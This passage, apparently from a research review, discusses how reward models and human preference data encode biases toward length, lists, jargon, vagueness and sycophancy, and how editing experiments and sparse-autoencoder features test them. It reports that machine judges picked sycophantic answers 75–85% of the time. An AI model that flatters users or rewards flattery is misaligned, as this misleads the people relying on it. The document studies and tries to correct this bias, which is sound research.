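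The models in this study are long out of date, but its finding is about readers, and later work supports it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that people overestimated how often models' answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

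Hedging helps only if the hedges appear on replies that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to all the wrong replies and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong replies fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. When the system used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, only 69% of the hedged replies were wrong. Acceptance of the correct replies it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, and the benefit on wrong replies was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

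The wording of a hedge may also matter. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate. These hedges also made people less confident in the model and less willing to act on its answers, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on these ratings. Training a model on such ratings could therefore remove the hedges that helped people most.

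People often say they want to know how sure a chatbot is. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) agreed that this would be useful, and one preferred a percentage for a question about a drug. But another comment in the study suggests that a confidence label can mislead much as an assertive tone can, because the participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer.

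## Testing which features cause a preference

A feature can have a large revealed weight even if it has no effect on what people choose. Suppose readers care only about information, and choose the more informative of two answers 90% of the time. In 80% of pairs, the longer answer is also the more informative one. The longer answer then wins

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the time, although length has no effect on anyone's choice. Statisticians call this confounding.

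An analyst could also try to measure information and adjust for it, but that works only if the measure is accurate. Suppose a program correctly identifies the more informative answer in 80% of pairs, whichever answer is longer. The answer it picks wins 85% of the time when it is the longer one and 50% when it is the shorter one. With a perfect measure, both figures would be 90%, so the program's errors make length still seem to matter after the adjustment. The text measures in the PRISM reanalysis were probably much less accurate than this program.

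Researchers can test whether padding causes a preference by padding an answer without adding information, then asking people to choose between the padded and unpadded versions. Readers who care only about information will choose the padded version 50% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, the padding itself attracts them, and if they choose it less often, the padding puts them off.

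### Editing answers

This method is called counterfactual editing because the edited answer shows what the original would have been like with only one feature changed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used it on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with users and echoing their views. For each feature, they followed the same steps with 100 questions.

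1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to add the feature.
3. GPT-4o rewrote that version to remove the feature again.
4. People and models chose between the two rewritten versions.

Removing the feature again is a precaution from an earlier method called RATE. Any rewrite can also change an answer's tone or fix small faults, so comparing a rewritten answer with an untouched one would mix the effects of those changes with the feature's effect.

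Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The models tested were four reward models trained on the same collection of preference pairs, and three machine judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The table shows how often people and the reward models chose the version with more of the feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
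| List formatting | about 90% | 90% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less than people |

The reward models also chose vague answers about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. The people in that test were three of the researchers, because the questions were about language processing research.

Associations can mislead, as the results for jargon show. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, it was labelled the better answer 54% of the time. In the edited pairs, people chose the answer with jargon only 21% of the time. Perhaps answers with jargon tend to come from better models, so people choose them despite the jargon. For lists, the association was too weak, at 66% in the training data compared with about 90% in the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a feature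 stands out more when little else differs. The questions and annotators also differed between the two sets of pairs.

### Machine judges and flattery

The three machine judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With roughly 100 pairs, the human figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that people are indifferent to flattery. Half of them might like it and half dislike it, or their choices might be close to random. On the measure of agreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, three people choosing at random would score 75%, and the raters of the sycophantic pairs scored 74%. The reward models contradicted the majority on 41% of these pairs, but if the raters' choices were close to random, no judge could reliably match the majority.

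The test was also mild. GPT-4o had instructions not to make the flattery "over the top", and the questions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", didn't express the raters' own opinions, so raters saw replies that agreed with someone else. In PRISM-X, where people rated their own conversations, more sycophantic models earned higher ratings, although this was only an association. Repeating the editing experiment with questions that express each rater's real opinions would show whether people also resist flattery directed at themselves.

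### Repairing the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. Since only the rejected answers have the feature, this training should make the models less likely to reward it.

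On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39% to 33%, and the gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from about 20 percentage points to 10. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. When the researchers treated length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' preference for longer answers fell from 60% to 45%, compared with 34% for people.

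For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about four or five points, though these increases could be due to chance. The original reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so they had no excess preference to correct, and the training could only lower the rate. A team should therefore measure people's preference for a feature before treating it as a bias, and stop the correction when the model's rate matches theirs.

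The researchers retrained only the reward models, so this repair also did not change the machine judges, which had the strongest preference for sycophantic answers.

### Can one feature change alone?

For the length test, GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer but change "nothing" else, which is hard to do. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon. The sample sycophantic answer drops the plain version's reference to research, so people who reject it may be objecting to the missing evidence.

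An editing experiment therefore measures the effect of a particular kind of edit. Its result for length applies to the way GPT-4o lengthens answers. An older test by Zheng and colleagues came closer to changing length alone, because it padded answers with reworded copies of their own list items.

Researchers can check whether an edit changed other attributes by asking a separate group to rate both versions on them, then discarding pairs in which those ratings differ. They can also edit the same feature in several ways, for instance by lengthening answers with repetition, examples or caveats. If people react differently to each, "length" is probably too broad to have a single weight.

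Some attributes can't be separated even in principle. Nobody can make an answer more accurate without changing what it claims, or vaguer without removing detail. An experiment can only estimate the combined effect of such attributes.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Editing can test only the features that someone thought to edit. To find others, researchers look inside a language model. As the model reads a text, each layer represents it as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. People can often name these entries, which are also called features.

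If x is the list of activations, the version of the autoencoder described here computes

z = the K largest values of W(x − b)

and reconstructs x as Vz + b. Training adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. Because only K features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in something that recurs across many texts.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on these features. They first trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text. They then removed the layers above and trained the rest on 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder fixed. The reward is a plain weighted sum:

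reward = sum of (strength of feature × weight of feature)

GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activated them.

| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight | A text that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a solved maths problem |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
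| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of a theft |

The feature names are guesses. The "ethical considerations" feature might partly track the polite phrases that often end a refusal, such as an offer to answer further questions, which has little to do with ethics. If so, SARM rewards polite wording, which isn't clear from the feature's name.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1, so making the reward readable didn't obviously make it less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed elsewhere.

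### People's preferences or the model's

That intervention shows that the feature affects SARM's scores, which follows from the formula, but not that it affects people's preferences. A reward model can learn to use a feature that merely accompanies what people like, as with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to preference datasets more directly. The method finds features that differ between the two answers in a pair, such as emoji use, then estimates which ones predict the annotators' choices. The paper reports that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal across seven datasets.

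The method also separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers in nearly every pair use lists, we can learn little from the labels about whether people like lists. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits preferred in different datasets and found that structured formatting was a relevant difference in 71% of pairs from public arenas but only 20% of PRISM pairs. The arena data also showed no preference for politeness, unlike the other datasets. A weight estimated from one dataset may therefore not apply to another.

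These features are correlated with human choices but may not cause them. For example, emojis may predict a choice because they accompany a friendly tone. Discovery is most useful for suggesting features to test by editing, since it can find ones that nobody suspected.

Researchers can analyse a machine judge in the same way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that sparse autoencoders found much more interpretable features of machine preferences than the alternatives did. Having people and a machine label the same pairs would reveal features that the machine rewards and people don't.

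Mixing up the two kinds of label can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that strengthened or weakened features inside a language model to fit a set of preferences. They then switched off its control of either style features, such as formatting and punctuation, or features related to honesty, safety and ethics. In the smaller of two models, switching off control of the style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off control of the others raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, style features had about 37 times the effect in this model and about 6 times in the larger one.

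A reward model had annotated the preference data, so this result is evidence of what that reward model favoured, not of whether people care more about style than honesty. The add-on also cut the larger model's score on school mathematics from 76% to zero, so its effects may not resemble those of ordinary training.

### Machine scores with human weights

If machines can score each attribute reliably, people need only show how much each one matters. A simple version of this division of labour is

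score of answer = sum of (human weight × machine score for attribute),

with the weights fitted to human choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. Estimating 20 weights should take far fewer labels than training a whole reward model.

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate version to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes. They chose 19 attributes. Nine concern style and manner, such as humour, verbosity and politeness, and ten are basic values, such as security and tradition.

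1. A large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrote comments at five levels of each attribute. At the lowest level of supportiveness, for example, a comment mocks the post, and at the highest it thanks the writer for raising the subject.
2. For each attribute, a small model learned to tell which of two versions had more of it. These models were right on over 98% of new pairs.
3. A preference model learned from the votes, using both the text and the small models' internal representations. It assigned each attribute a weight that could change with the comment and the community.
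4. During training, the program increasingly often hid the attribute information, so that the finished model could work from the text alone.

PrefPalette was right on 84.9% of pairs, averaged over 45 communities. GPT-4o was right on 57.9%, and the 46.6% improvement the paper claims is the relative difference between these two figures. But GPT-4o received only a prompt, while PrefPalette learned from the communities' past votes. A better comparison is a trained model without the attributes, which scored 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 points. On comments from a later month, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3%, still slightly ahead of the others.

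The weights look plausible. Verbosity mattered most in a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm in one about obeying instructions maliciously. But the weights are always positive and add up to one, so they show how much the model draws on an attribute, not whether people like it. When Li and colleagues checked the weights, they found a correlation of only 0.12 between a comment's length and its votes in the history forum, so length accounts for about 1% of the variation in votes. In a forum for animated images, the correlation was −0.06.

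Votes are also an imperfect measure of preference. Adding information about when comments appeared raised the accuracy of a model without attributes from 80.9% to 83.7%, a larger gain than adding attributes produced. PrefPalette learned from thousands of pairs per community, so it provides no evidence that attributes reduce the number of human labels needed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, came closer to testing the saving. They selected 256 autoencoder features that were active much more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and trained a small network to combine them. With about 1,000 labelled pairs, it matched or beat most conventional reward models on truthfulness and safety, with less than 1% as many trained parameters. But their truthfulness pairs came from a benchmark that labels which answer is true, and people choosing for themselves might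 weigh truth differently.

### Detailed feedback on images

Detailed scores can also make a model worse. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, compared two ways of predicting how satisfied people would be with about 5,000 generated images, each rated by nine people. One model learned directly from the overall ratings. The other first predicted up to 12 attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum. Machines supplied the attribute scores, which included brightness, distortion and how well the image matched the prompt.

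The direct model predicted people's ratings better and needed only one rating per image instead of one for every attribute. But its better predictions didn't noticeably improve the images it chose. When each model chose images from a new set, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5% of cases.

People may have cared about attributes that weren't on the list, or the machine's scores may not have matched human perception. To distinguish these explanations, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule. The rule used the machine's scores to classify each image as good or bad, checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic.

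| Attributes given to the model | Result compared with learning from the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| The three in the rule | Better |
| Those three and five others | Little further benefit |
| Only attributes outside the rule | Much worse |

Detailed ratings therefore helped when the researchers already knew which attributes mattered, but with real people, they are usually trying to find that out. The artificial test also removed any error in the attribute scores, because the same scores determined the right answer.

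The study gives a practical reason for having machines score attributes. People took 53 seconds on average to compare two images overall, but about 186 seconds in total to compare them on the eight image qualities. They were unsure more than 80% of the time when judging whether the images were funny or disturbing.

### When a weighted sum fails

A weighted sum lets any strength make up for any weakness. Suppose being true adds 2 points to an answer's score and good style adds up to 3. A true answer in a poor style scores 2 and a false one in an excellent style scores 3, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the false answer 73% of the time. But someone who has noticed the error might never choose the false answer, however well written it is.

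Researchers could test this with the earlier question about South Africa's president. They would write four answers, naming either Cyril Ramaphosa or Jacob Zuma in either a plain or a polished style, and tell the raters which name is right. If raters choose the polished version 73% of the time when both answers are true, a weighted sum predicts that they will also choose it 73% of the time when both are false. A fall to 50% would mean that style matters only in true answers, and no fixed pair of weights could produce both results. Comparing only the polished false answer with the plain true one wouldn't be enough, because a very large weight on truth could also make the true one win every time.

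The raters have to know which answer is false, because Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone can hide errors. In ordinary preference data, style may seem to make up for a falsehood that readers never noticed.

None of the studies above ran this test. PrefPalette allows weights to vary with context, and was 0.9 points more accurate than a simpler version that added the attribute scores to the text. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that factual correctness isn't among its 19 attributes. Collins and colleagues list the limits of their attribute model as one possible reason it predicted human ratings poorly. SARM did well with a plain sum, but one of its 65,536 features could represent a combination, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer. A short list of separate attributes includes such combinations only if someone adds them.

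If people do treat truth as a condition, a team could check accuracy first and compare style only among the answers that pass. Errors in the check would then matter more. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of true answers, those answers are excluded however good they are, whereas a weighted sum would only lower their scores.
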